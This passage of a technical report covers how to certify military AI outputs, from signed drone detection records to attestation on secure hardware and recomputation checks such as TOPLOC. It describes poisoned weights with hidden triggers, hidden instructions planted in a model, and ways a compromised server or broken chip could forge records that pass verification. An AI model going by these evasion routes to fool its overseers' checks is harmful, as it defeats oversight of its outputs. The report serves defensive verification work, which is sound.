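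If an attacker planted a hidden trigger during training, the supplier would unknowingly sign the poisoned weights. A customer could not detect the trigger by repeating the training and comparing hashes, because the hashes would differ even without it. A matching hash shows that the weights have not changed since the supplier signed them, but it is not evidence about the training data or method.

Some steps around training give the same output every time, and Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking those by repeating them. Shrinking the weights to fit a drone's chip is often such a step, so an armed force could shrink the supplier's original file itself and compare the result's hash with that of the file the contractor delivered. Training itself would still need other evidence, such as tests for poisoning.

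### The signed result record

After each inference, the device fills in a record R and signs it with its secret key k:

R = (H(x), H(w), H(c), y, t, d, n)

σ = Sign(k, R)

H is the hash function, and σ is the signature. The other symbols stand for the input (x), the weights (w), the code and its settings (c), the output (y), the time (t), the device's number (d) and a counter that rises by one with each record (n). In the drone example, x is the original frame, and c includes the software that shrinks it for the detector. A record might look like this:

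| Field | Example | Bytes | How the ground station uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(x) | 7c1e… | 48 | Keeps it, to identify the frame later |
| H(w) | a40b… | 48 | Compares it with the approved weights |
| H(c) | 19d2… | 48 | Compares it with the approved software |
| y | Truck, 0.91, position | 24 | Shows it on the map |
| t | 14:32:07 | 8 | Rejects or marks old results |
| d | Drone 17 | 4 | Selects the public key for the check |
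| n | 4,103 | 4 | Rejects repeated messages |

The record is 184 bytes, but the drone doesn't have to send all of it. The station already has the hashes of the approved weights and software, so the drone can leave them out. That reduces the message to 88 bytes plus the signature, compared with 40 bytes for an unsigned detection. The station puts the hashes back and checks the signature on the complete record. If the drone had signed the hash of any other weights, the check would fail.

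The station cannot check H(x) immediately, because the frame never left the drone. For now, the hash serves as a commitment. If the drone returns, analysts can take the frame from its storage, check that it matches the hash, and see what the detector was given. If the enemy shoots the drone down, the analysts may never be able to do this.

One signature has to cover all the fields. If the drone signed the output and the time separately, an enemy could attach a new time to an old detection.

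In the headquarters example, x consists of several hundred reports. H(x) can be the root of a hash tree over them, so an officer can later confirm that a particular report was among the inputs without retrieving the rest.

### Stopping old messages from passing as new

A recording of a genuine message has a valid signature. To reject it, the station remembers the highest counter it has accepted from each drone and compares the time in the record with its own clock. It accepts a record as current only if

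n > n_last and |T − t| ≤ Δ

where n_last is that highest counter, T is the time on the station's clock, and Δ is the largest difference it allows, say ten seconds. Suppose the last accepted record was number 4,102 and an enemy retransmits number 3,250 from yesterday. The counter is too low, and the enemy cannot raise it without invalidating the signature.

An enemy near the drone could also record message 4,103 while jamming the station, then transmit it an hour later. Only the time check would catch this, because the station has never received that number. The counter is still necessary because a message repeated after three seconds could pass the time check and make one truck look like two.

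On a poor link, message 4,105 may arrive before 4,104. The station can allow for this by recording which of the last 64 numbers it has received and accepting each one only once. The operator can also see from missing numbers that messages were lost or jammed. The drone must keep its counter in memory that survives a loss of power. Otherwise it would start again from 1 after a restart, and the station would reject all its genuine messages.

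Clocks drift slowly. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, so a drone that sets its clock before take-off will stay within ten seconds for more than five days. False satellite signals are a bigger danger. If an enemy uses them to move the drone's clock an hour ahead, the station will reject the drone's messages, but the enemy can record those messages and transmit them an hour later, when their timestamps look right. The drone should therefore ignore sudden jumps in satellite time. If the link works in both directions, the station can also send a random number for the drone to include in its next record, which shows that the record is no older than the request.

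When the link is down, the drone can store signed records and send them later. A strict time limit would discard them all, even though a truck's position at 14:32 may still be useful at 15:10. It is better to log these records and show their age, and keep the ten-second limit for results that could trigger a strike.

### NATO's labels

The NATO standard STANAG 4774 defines a confidentiality label for data, and STANAG 4778 defines how to bind labels and other descriptions to the data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) presents consistent binding as a necessary step towards trust between partners who share information.

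Isode (2026), a company that sells military messaging software, gives an example of a label from a 2025 NATO interoperability trial. The label lists the security policy, the classification (SECRET), the country that may receive the data (Australia), a creation date and a review date. Software checks the label against a user's clearance to determine whether that person may see the message.

These labels control who may read data, so a label alone does not protect against tampering. STANAG 4778 includes an optional signature. According to Isode, the signature lets a recipient check that the label is valid and belongs to this data, and that the data has not changed since it was labelled. It can usually also identify the sender. *SDoT Labelling Service 2*, an entry in NATO's product catalogue, describes an existing product that cryptographically links labels to classified data.

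An armed force that wants these standards to protect integrity has to require the signed option. It also has to plan for gateways between networks, which may translate a label from one country's policy to another's. Changing a signed label invalidates the signature, so the gateway must sign again, and the recipient then has to trust the gateway. The label's size is also a problem for the drone, since the example label is about 500 characters long, several times the size of a detection. The drone could use one of the more compact encodings that STANAG 4774 allows, or the ground station could add the label when the message arrives.

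### Keys on devices that an enemy can capture

A device's secret key should be in a chip that signs on request but never releases the key. An attacker may still be able to work out the key by measuring the chip's power use or causing errors while it signs. *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, from the US standards institute NIST, notes that such attacks can extract a key without breaking the mathematics. The standard's default method makes these attacks harder by using fresh random numbers for each signature.

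A captor may not need to extract the key, because if the drone still has power, its chip may sign whatever the captor gives it. Designers can make the chip erase the key when someone opens the casing or when the drone has been out of contact for too long. Each drone should also have its own key, so that losing one drone does not compromise the others.

The other stations then have to stop accepting the lost drone's key. On the internet, a computer can look up whether a key has been cancelled, but a ground station under jamming cannot. Expiry dates work without a network, so before each mission headquarters can issue a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to drone 17 until 20:00. If the enemy captures the drone at 10:00, a station that has not been notified could accept false messages for ten hours. A shorter period reduces this risk, but stations will then reject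 messages from a working drone that could not renew its certificate in time. Headquarters can also send a signed list of cancelled keys by radio or courier, with a date that shows how old each station's copy is.

Cancelling a key also affects records dated before the capture. The captor can put any time in a new record, so a station should not accept one just because it is dated 09:30. Records the station had received by 10:00 are still good.

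### Quantum-resistant signatures and their size

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public key in the most widely used signature methods, which are RSA and methods based on elliptic curves, such as Ed25519. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a solution. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains that nobody is believed to have such a computer yet, and that the danger is that someone will one day forge signatures under a key that people still trust.

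A detection that matters for only an hour is therefore safe from a machine built ten years from now. Keys built into long-lived equipment are at greater risk. The NSA treats firmware, the basic software in a device's chips, as the most urgent case because the code that checks firmware signatures is often hard to replace.

The NSA's rules apply to US national security systems, which include many military ones. They allow the quantum-resistant method ML-DSA-87 for every kind of signature. For software and firmware they also allow two older methods, LMS and XMSS, which use up part of the secret key with each signature. Restoring a backup can cause a part to be reused, which makes the signatures less secure, so the NSA wants hardware to track which parts have been used. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* reports that new purchases must support the approved methods from 1 January 2027, with some exceptions.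 According to slides by Stern (2026), all equipment should be capable of quantum resistance by 2030, and all the systems should have it by 2031.

Ordinary computers have also become better at attacking old RSA keys. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of GPUs can now break 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits remain far out of reach of this method, but any old radio or sensor that still relies on 1,024 bits needs replacing.

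Quantum-resistant signatures are much longer, which matters most on a weak radio link. The last column below adds the 88 bytes of the drone's shortened record.

| Method | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Quantum-resistant | Drone message (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | No | 152 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Yes | 2,508 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Yes | 3,397 |
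| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Yes | 4,715 |

A message signed with ML-DSA-87 is 31 times as long as one signed with Ed25519. The smaller versions of ML-DSA would shorten the message, but the NSA does not allow them for these systems. The station should load each drone's public key before take-off so that the drone does not have to transmit the key as well.

The drone could also sign detections in batches. One ML-DSA-87 signature for 50 records adds about 93 bytes per record, but the station has to wait for the whole batch. For detections the station needs immediately, each message could instead carry a message authentication code, a value of 48 bytes or less that the drone computes from the record and a secret it shares with the station. These codes resist quantum computers, but anyone who steals the station's copy of the secret can forge the drone's messages. As a reasonable compromise,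 the drone could send a code with each detection and a signature for the batch when the link allows.

### False results with valid signatures

An intruder who controls the drone's computer can write a record that contains the hash of the approved weights, the hash of a real frame and the output "no vehicle", then have the chip sign it. The counter and time will be correct, and the station will accept the record, even if the detector found a launcher or never ran.

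The blogger vrypan proposes a similar certificate for AI results but acknowledges that it does not prove the model ran correctly. It shows only that the signer vouches for the result. Signed software has the same weakness. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised build system can insert malicious code and still produce valid signatures, citing the doctored LiteLLM release as an example.

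The intruder can lie about what the detector found but cannot forge a new frame with the camera's signature, because the camera has a separate key. An analyst who later recovers the real frame can therefore run the approved model on it and expose the lie. For evidence at the time of the decision, the station needs something the intruder does not control, such as a chip that can attest to the software on the drone.

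## Using secure hardware to show which model ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Keeping the signing key inside the TEE with the program that uses it makes it harder for an intruder to get a valid signature on a false result. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the chip about the software loaded on it. Cloud companies sell this protection as confidential computing, mainly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. An armed force that wants to certify results needs the attestation more than the secrecy.

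### How a chip attests to its software

Products differ in detail, but most follow the same sequence:

1. In the factory, the maker puts a secret key into each chip, where software cannot read it. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which identifies the chip as genuine.
2. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the chip runs first. It hashes the next piece of software before running it, that piece hashes the one after it, and so on. The chip combines these hashes in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite.
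3. The recipient sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the register's value, the random number and a short piece of data from the running program.
4. The recipient checks the maker's certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the register's value with the approved one.

In step 2, the chip updates the register by the rule

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(s))

where m is the register's value, s is the software about to run, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. A toy version, with small numbers in place of hashes, multiplies the old value by 10, adds the number of the next piece and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the firmware is 3, the operating system 8 and the AI program 5, the register goes from 0 to 3, then 38, then 94. If an intruder replaces the operating system with one numbered 9, the register ends at 7 instead. The false operating system cannot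 prevent this, because the firmware measured it before it ran. In the toy version, the intruder could bring the total back to 94 by making the last piece 92. With a real hash function, nobody knows how to find such a piece.

The officials who tested the software build it, calculate what the register should contain and sign that result as the approved value. Each update changes the approved value and requires a new entry in the registry of approved versions.

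### How a summary gets its certificate

In the headquarters example, the language model runs on a server with one or more ordinary processors and several GPUs, all of which need protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes such a server. Intel's TDX technology isolates a virtual machine (a software computer with its own operating system) from the rest of the server. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPUs and encrypts the traffic to and between them. A recipient has to check attestations from both the Intel processor and the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted link only after its attestation has passed.

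Once the protected program is running, it hashes the weights and compares them with the approved manifest. It then creates a new pair of signing keys, whose secret half exists only in protected memory, and gives the chip a hash of the public half to include in the attestation:

A = Sign(k_chip, (m, r, H(p)))

Here k_chip is the chip's own key, r is the recipient's random number and p is the new public key. For each summary, the program fills in the result record described earlier and signs it with the new secret key. An officer's software needs to check the attestation only once after each start. It then checks an ordinary signature on each summary.

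An intruder who controls the rest of the server can now stop the program or withhold a summary, but cannot get a signature on a ranking that the program did not produce. If nobody has broken the hardware's protections, a valid signature is good evidence that the approved model ran and that nobody altered its output. It is weaker evidence that the computation was correct, because a defective chip makes the same mistakes inside a TEE as outside it. The faulty core at Facebook that computed 1.1⁵³ as 0 could have produced that result with a valid attestation.

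### Attestable Audits

A supplier may refuse to share its model's weights with an armed force, and the force may refuse to show the supplier its classified test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model under these conditions and then show that each later answer came from the tested model. The paper addresses the same problem in civilian regulation.

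The supplier sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When someone later uses the model, another TEE loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the audit. Otherwise, it returns each answer with a new attestation that covers the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit score. If the model must be shrunk to fit smaller hardware, a TEE can first do the shrinking and attest that the small version came from the full one.

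The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU access at the time. The team used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, reduced to 4 bits each, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. Two tests measured general knowledge and summarising, and the third checked for toxic replies. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge accuracy | Summary score |
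|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 0.47 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 0.50 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 0.49 |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 0.58 |

The enclave slowed the same four cores by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, part of which stayed reserved for the host. The lack of a GPU had a much larger effect. A 500-token summary would take about four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU. The paper's introduction lists the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but based on the paper's own prices, that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48.

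The other set-ups were less accurate than the GPU mostly because they used smaller weights and let the model consider less text at once. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Their published protocol leaves out protection against replayed messages, so a military version would need counters and timestamps like those in the drone's records.

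The team suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use such attestations after an accident to show which model was driving. An inquiry into a drone strike could use them in the same way.

### Speed on current GPUs

GPUs with a confidential mode avoid most of the prototype's slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that a server with NVIDIA's B200 produced 1% to 3% fewer tokens in confidential mode with tuned software, and 30% to 40% fewer with standard software. Their employer, Confidential.ai, works in this field and has an interest in low figures, but they ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off, and they explain what causes the slowdown.

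The GPU's arithmetic is almost as fast with protection on as with it off. The delay comes from communication, because each command from the processor to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A test program that sent 181 commands per step ran 2.4 times slower with protection on. When the researchers recorded the whole step and sent it as one command, the slowdown shrank to 4%. Their figures exclude start-up and attestation time.

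Results for the older H100 vary more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found losses of 4% to 8%, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured drops of 15.0% and 17.5% for two models on a rented Google server, and the first token took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. The researchers had switched off Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned start-up software, so their setup was not quite what an armed force would use.

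On those figures, a headquarters would need about 18% to 21% more GPUs to do the same work, which is affordable for a model that reads several hundred reports a day.

Secure hardware protects the drone less well because of where the detector runs, not because of speed. The processors in small devices usually have a protected area for keys and small programs, but the detector runs outside it on an ordinary accelerator. Such a chip can attest to what the drone loaded at start-up. But if an intruder takes over the operating system in flight, the chip cannot stop them from changing "truck" to "no vehicle" before the protected area signs the message.

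### What a valid attestation can miss

An attestation covers only what the system was set up to measure. The start-up measurement typically includes the operating system and the serving program, which receives requests and runs the model, but not the weights, which are loaded later as a separate file of many gigabytes. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the weights were loaded later because the enclave had no permanent storage, so the enclave had to hash them itself and add the hash to the attestation. If designers forget that step, a server with a poisoned model produces the same measurements as a server with the approved one. The GPU's attestation would not reveal the difference, because it covers only the chip, its firmware and its mode.

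The software that serves the model causes the same problem if the machine downloads it after start-up. A recipient may then have good evidence that the machine ran an approved operating system, but none about the program that handled the reports.

Settings are easier to overlook because they are small. If someone raises the drone's reporting threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, the detector will still find the truck with a confidence of 0.91, but the drone will send nothing. In the headquarters example, someone could make the model ignore reports from a certain unit by adding one sentence to its standing instructions. The hash of the code, H(c), in every result record should therefore cover these settings. Designers should also remove any feature that allows changes after the measurement, such as remote login, automatic updates or a debugging mode. Even then, an attacker could exploit a bug in the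 running program without changing the start-up measurements.

An attestation may also come from the wrong machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection so that a user checked a genuine server but sent data to a compromised one. The weakness affected products including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. The recipient therefore has to know that the chip is one of its own, as well as that it is genuine and runs approved software.

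Finally, the whole scheme depends on the chip maker. A maker that signed a certificate for a false key could give any machine a valid identity, and a flaw in the maker's design can have the same effect. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for high-severity flaws in some versions of its TDX software. A month later, *Mior* (2026) described an attack on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, that lets someone who controls the server's host software read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations. The attack needs no physical access, so physically guarding the server would not prevent it.

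Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same work on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but an attacker who breaks any one of the machines can read the data, which is a serious drawback if the data is a list of targets. Armed forces outside the United States have a further concern, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

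### Physical attacks on secure processors

In 2025, university researchers defeated Intel's and AMD's protections three times with cheap devices fitted inside a server. The first two attacks were Battering RAM (SecurityWeek, *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*) and WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which also works on newer servers. A fourth attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026 and also worked on up-to-date machines.

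| Attack | Cost of parts | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Brief physical access | Contents of memory protected by Intel's SGX; a break of AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access | An Intel SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from a protected program on AMD |
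| DDRop | $159 | One short visit and control of the host software | Forged attestations on up-to-date Intel TDX |

For certification, a stolen attestation key is the worst of these losses. Whoever has it can sign a statement that any software is running on a genuine, protected chip. Chuang and colleagues used stolen keys to run GPU work with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation, and to present an attestation from another computer's GPU as their own. In the headquarters example, an attacker could run an altered model and still pass attestation, and the officer's software would accept the model's summaries.

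Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which made these attacks look like a concern only for rich states. The attack takes about three minutes, according to an account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). An investigator may also find nothing afterwards, since KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says its attack leaves no trace.

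Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel (2025) wrote that its memory encryption gives "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no fix either, saying that physical attacks are out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). It responded the same way to an attack through the motherboard (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*).

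These replies match what the companies had already published, but some users had not understood it. Asad and Grunseid state that the hardware detects replay attacks on memory, but Intel says it does not detect them when the attacker has physical access. Schnabl and colleagues likewise relied on memory encryption to keep physical attackers out, and said their design would also work on Intel's and AMD's chips.

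Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so a quick repair is unlikely. Intel recommends an optional, stronger mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that an attacker could still forge an attestation in that mode.

A guarded data centre can manage this risk, because an attacker has to get past the guards, open the right server and, for TEE.fail or DDRop, also control its software. Insiders and suppliers who could plant a device before delivery are the more realistic danger, so a headquarters should inspect memory modules on arrival and record who opens each server. It can also accept attestations only from listed chips in known locations, as Chuang and colleagues recommend. This is easier for an armed force than for a cloud customer, because the force owns its servers and can record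 every chip when it installs them.

### Drones that an enemy can capture

Someone who captures a drone has everything these attacks require and can work unobserved, with no time limit. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone, largely intact, and later showed aircraft it described as copies.

The devices from 2025 and 2026 fit the plug-in memory of large servers and would not work unchanged on a drone, whose memory chips are usually soldered to the board. That gives drones little protection, because many small processors do not encrypt their memory at all. If the captor extracts an attestation key, the damage depends on how the ground station checks it. A station that accepts any genuine chip of the right type would accept false messages from a whole fleet of invented drones. A station that accepts only chips on a list of individual chips limits the damage to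 the lost drone, as separate signing keys do.

Military engineers use the term "anti-tamper" for protection against this. The US Air Force leads the Pentagon's anti-tamper policy, which aims to prevent or delay enemies' use of critical technology from lost or exported weapons. Delay is a realistic aim, since a well-equipped laboratory can eventually open almost anything. The policy is public, but the techniques in particular weapons are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work. The US government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in *DOD Needs to Better Support Program Managers' Implementation of Anti-Tamper Protection* (2004) that managers had trouble deciding which technologies were critical, and that the protection could be costly.

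FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment, has four levels of physical security. At level 2, tampering must leave visible marks. At level 3, equipment with removable covers must erase its secret keys when someone opens a cover. At level 4, a complete protective envelope must detect attempts to get in from any direction. Only erasure helps on a drone that never comes back, because its owner can't inspect it for marks.

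The sensors that trigger erasure need a separate battery because they must work even when the drone is switched off. A captor may try to disable them by cooling the device or draining that battery. If the sensors are too sensitive, a hard landing could erase a working drone's keys, and the station would then reject everything the drone sends.

Some of this protection is moving into ordinary chips. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. Laboratories often attack a chip from that side because fewer layers of metal cover the circuits there. Protecting the connection between a processor and separate memory chips would still require a different defence.

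### Hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal addresses the harder case where the chip's owner is suspected of cheating. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival states could check what each other's AI chips do. Each AI chip would have a "guarantee processor" beside it, which could support verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. Both would sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

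Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial products are good enough. Chip companies design against less determined attackers and hurry to release new models, and buyers can seldom judge how secure a chip is. Engineers can check software and logic designs with mathematical methods, but these work much less well for physical defences. Aarne and Petrie therefore favour open designs that outside experts can examine, and think the enclosure in particular may need a completely new design.

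Countries that cannot agree on a design could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different outputs. They could also put one country's enclosure inside another's. In the study's illustration, such duplication might raise what protection costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. An alliance whose members do not fully trust one another's suppliers could do the same.

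The study includes military AI among the risks that these guarantees could address. It considers checks on sensitive facilities and on "cyber-physical systems", such as drones, and suggests that comprehensive verification of AI chips could support targeted checks on military systems. An armed force that only wants to check its own equipment has a simpler task, because no rival has to trust the design, but it would still need the strong enclosure. Aarne and Petrie aim their scheme at the most powerful AI chips, so it would probably cover the servers at headquarters long before it covered the drone.

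## Recomputing results and comparing them

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. A recipient who has the approved model and the original input can check the output without an attestation by running the model again on a second machine and comparing the results. If they match, either the first machine computed the result correctly or both machines made the same mistake. The recipient loads a separate copy of the weights, so a match is also evidence that the first machine used the approved model.

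Recomputing results costs a headquarters a second machine and some electricity. With the drone, the difficulty is getting the input to the checker. An uncompressed full-HD frame is about 6 megabytes, which would take more than eight minutes to send at 100 kilobits a second. A second chip on board can repeat the detector's work during the flight. Without one, analysts have to wait until the drone returns to check the results.

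### Why honest machines give different answers

As in training, the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. A GPU computes each number in a layer by adding thousands of products in parallel groups. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traces the grouping to both hardware and software. The chip's circuits fix the order within small blocks. An A100, for instance, adds eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations of chip group them differently. Software sets the rest of the order, partly according to the size of the job.

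A server usually processes several requests together, in a batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many others are in its batch. The contents of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests.

For the drone's detector, a rounding difference might change a score from 0.9100 to 0.9101, which matters only near the reporting threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, one machine could compute 0.5001 and report a truck while another computes 0.4999 and reports nothing. The effect on a language model can be much larger, because each token depends on the ones before it. If "depot" and "bridge" have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them and change the rest of the summary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts,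 even though it always chose the highest-scoring token. Comparing the hashes of two summaries would therefore cause many false alarms.

One remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Cankaya, an early version reduced the server's output by about 20%, while DeepSeek-V4's developers report minimal overhead for theirs. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a fixed order stops the GPU from dividing each job in the fastest way. It proposes that the server generate text normally, recheck the tokens in a fixed order, and go back to the point of any mismatch.

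### Reproducing a result bit for bit

Cankaya found that a server can keep its ordinary, fast software if it records the conditions of each computation. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things were the same:

1. the type of GPU
2. the weights, in the exact format the server used
3. the way the server divided the model among its GPUs
4. the versions of all the software
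5. the batch size at each step.

Cankaya ran one model ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products and found no variation within any product. Results from the H100 and H200 also matched, because the two have the same arithmetic circuits, but results from the A100 and H100 did not. A headquarters that wants exact comparisons therefore needs a checking machine with the same generation of GPU as the original machine.

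The alternative is to imitate the GPU in software. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that copies every rounding step of the A100, H100, L40 and L40S, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In one test with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from the GPU. The program also matched an H100 in confidential mode, so an armed force could combine exact recomputation with secure hardware. The program failed on some very short texts on the H100, where NVIDIA's library used a proprietary routine that it did not cover.

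Software cannot reproduce its results exactly if it uses atomic additions, in which parallel parts of a program add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found atomic additions only in certain routines for models with weights stored as small integers, so engineers who shrink a model this way should check which routine their software uses.

When results are reproducible, the check is pass or fail, and an intruder can't pass off tampering as rounding error. The server can add a hash of the numbers in the model's last layer to its signed record, and the checker recomputes the hash and compares the two. The record already covers the weights, code and settings, but the batch size changes from step to step, so the server must log it separately.

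A supplier that will not share its weights can still allow recomputation inside a trusted execution environment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a scheme, which reruns recorded blocks of the computation and tolerates small numerical differences.

### TOPLOC

When the checking machine has a different type of GPU, the check has to tolerate some rounding. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a compact record of a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. It works as follows:

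1. Once every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, with their positions. Rounding affects large numbers least.
2. The server finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and saves its coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, whereas the full set of activations would take 262 kilobytes.
3. The checker feeds the finished text into its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest numbers and compares them with the record. It accepts the text if the differences are within set limits.

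The records for a 500-token summary and its prompt take up about 4.4 kilobytes. Checking is faster than writing because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token. Ong and colleagues say checking can be up to 100 times faster, but Karvonen and colleagues say it is usually three to five times faster.

In tests with 2,000 prompts, TOPLOC accepted every honest output from four models and rejected every output that came from a different model than the server claimed. It also caught every case in which the researchers had added a hidden instruction, such as to avoid discussing poverty. It accepted text generated on an A100 and checked on a consumer GPU, and vice versa. When the GPUs differed, the average difference in the digits never exceeded 6.3, against a limit of 10. When a server used 16-bit numbers but claimed 32-bit, the average was at least 27,892, against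 a limit of 256.

Even with a true error rate of 0.15%, 2,000 trials would produce no errors one time in twenty. At 300 summaries a day, that error rate would cause a false alarm about every two days.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic is small, and that they did not test whether the method detects compression of the model's working memory. They also note that someone could search for prompts that make rounding errors unusually large, so that uncorrupted results fail the check. An enemy who knew the model might plant such text in a report.

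The most serious gap for a headquarters is that TOPLOC does not show who wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a server can run the approved model over any text and produce a perfect record. An intruder could therefore write a false target ranking by hand and attach records that pass. For the same reason, the check misses a server that writes with a model that needs less compute and uses the approved one only to make the records.

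Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by checking the choice of each token. Language models usually add some randomness to that choice, but a computer's random numbers follow from a starting value called a seed. If the server and the checker use the same seed, the score of each possible token i is

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's own score, T sets the amount of randomness and g_i is the random number from the seed. The server should pick the token with the highest z. The checker computes the same scores and measures how far the server's token falls below the top one. Suppose the checker gets 12.40 for "depot", 12.39 for "bridge" and 3.10 for "school". If the summary says "bridge", the gap is 0.01 and rounding could explain it. If it says "school", the gap is 9.30 and somebody has interfered.

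In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original. It adds no data beyond the seed. Someone other than the server should choose the seed, because an intruder could otherwise try many seeds and keep the most useful answer.

This check can still miss a swap between two tokens with nearly equal scores. It may also miss a single changed word, because the standard version averages over many tokens and caps large gaps. The paper describes variants that give rare, large gaps more weight. These would suit a headquarters better, because an enemy may need to change only one place name.

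### Checking a random path through the model

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid rerunning the model at all. The server saves the trace of the inference, which is the list of all its activations, and commits to it with a hash tree. The checker then picks a random number in the output, a random one of the numbers that fed into it, and so on back to the input. At each step it tests whether

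a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

Here a_j is the number under test, the a_i are its inputs, the w_ij are the approved weights, and φ is a fixed function applied to the sum. The server must reveal all these values and show that they belong to its commitments.

The method relies on trace separation, the observation that two models with clearly different outputs must also differ internally. Testing isolated numbers would often miss these internal differences, because they appear mostly in the later layers. A path always includes those layers and ends at the input, which the server cannot change.

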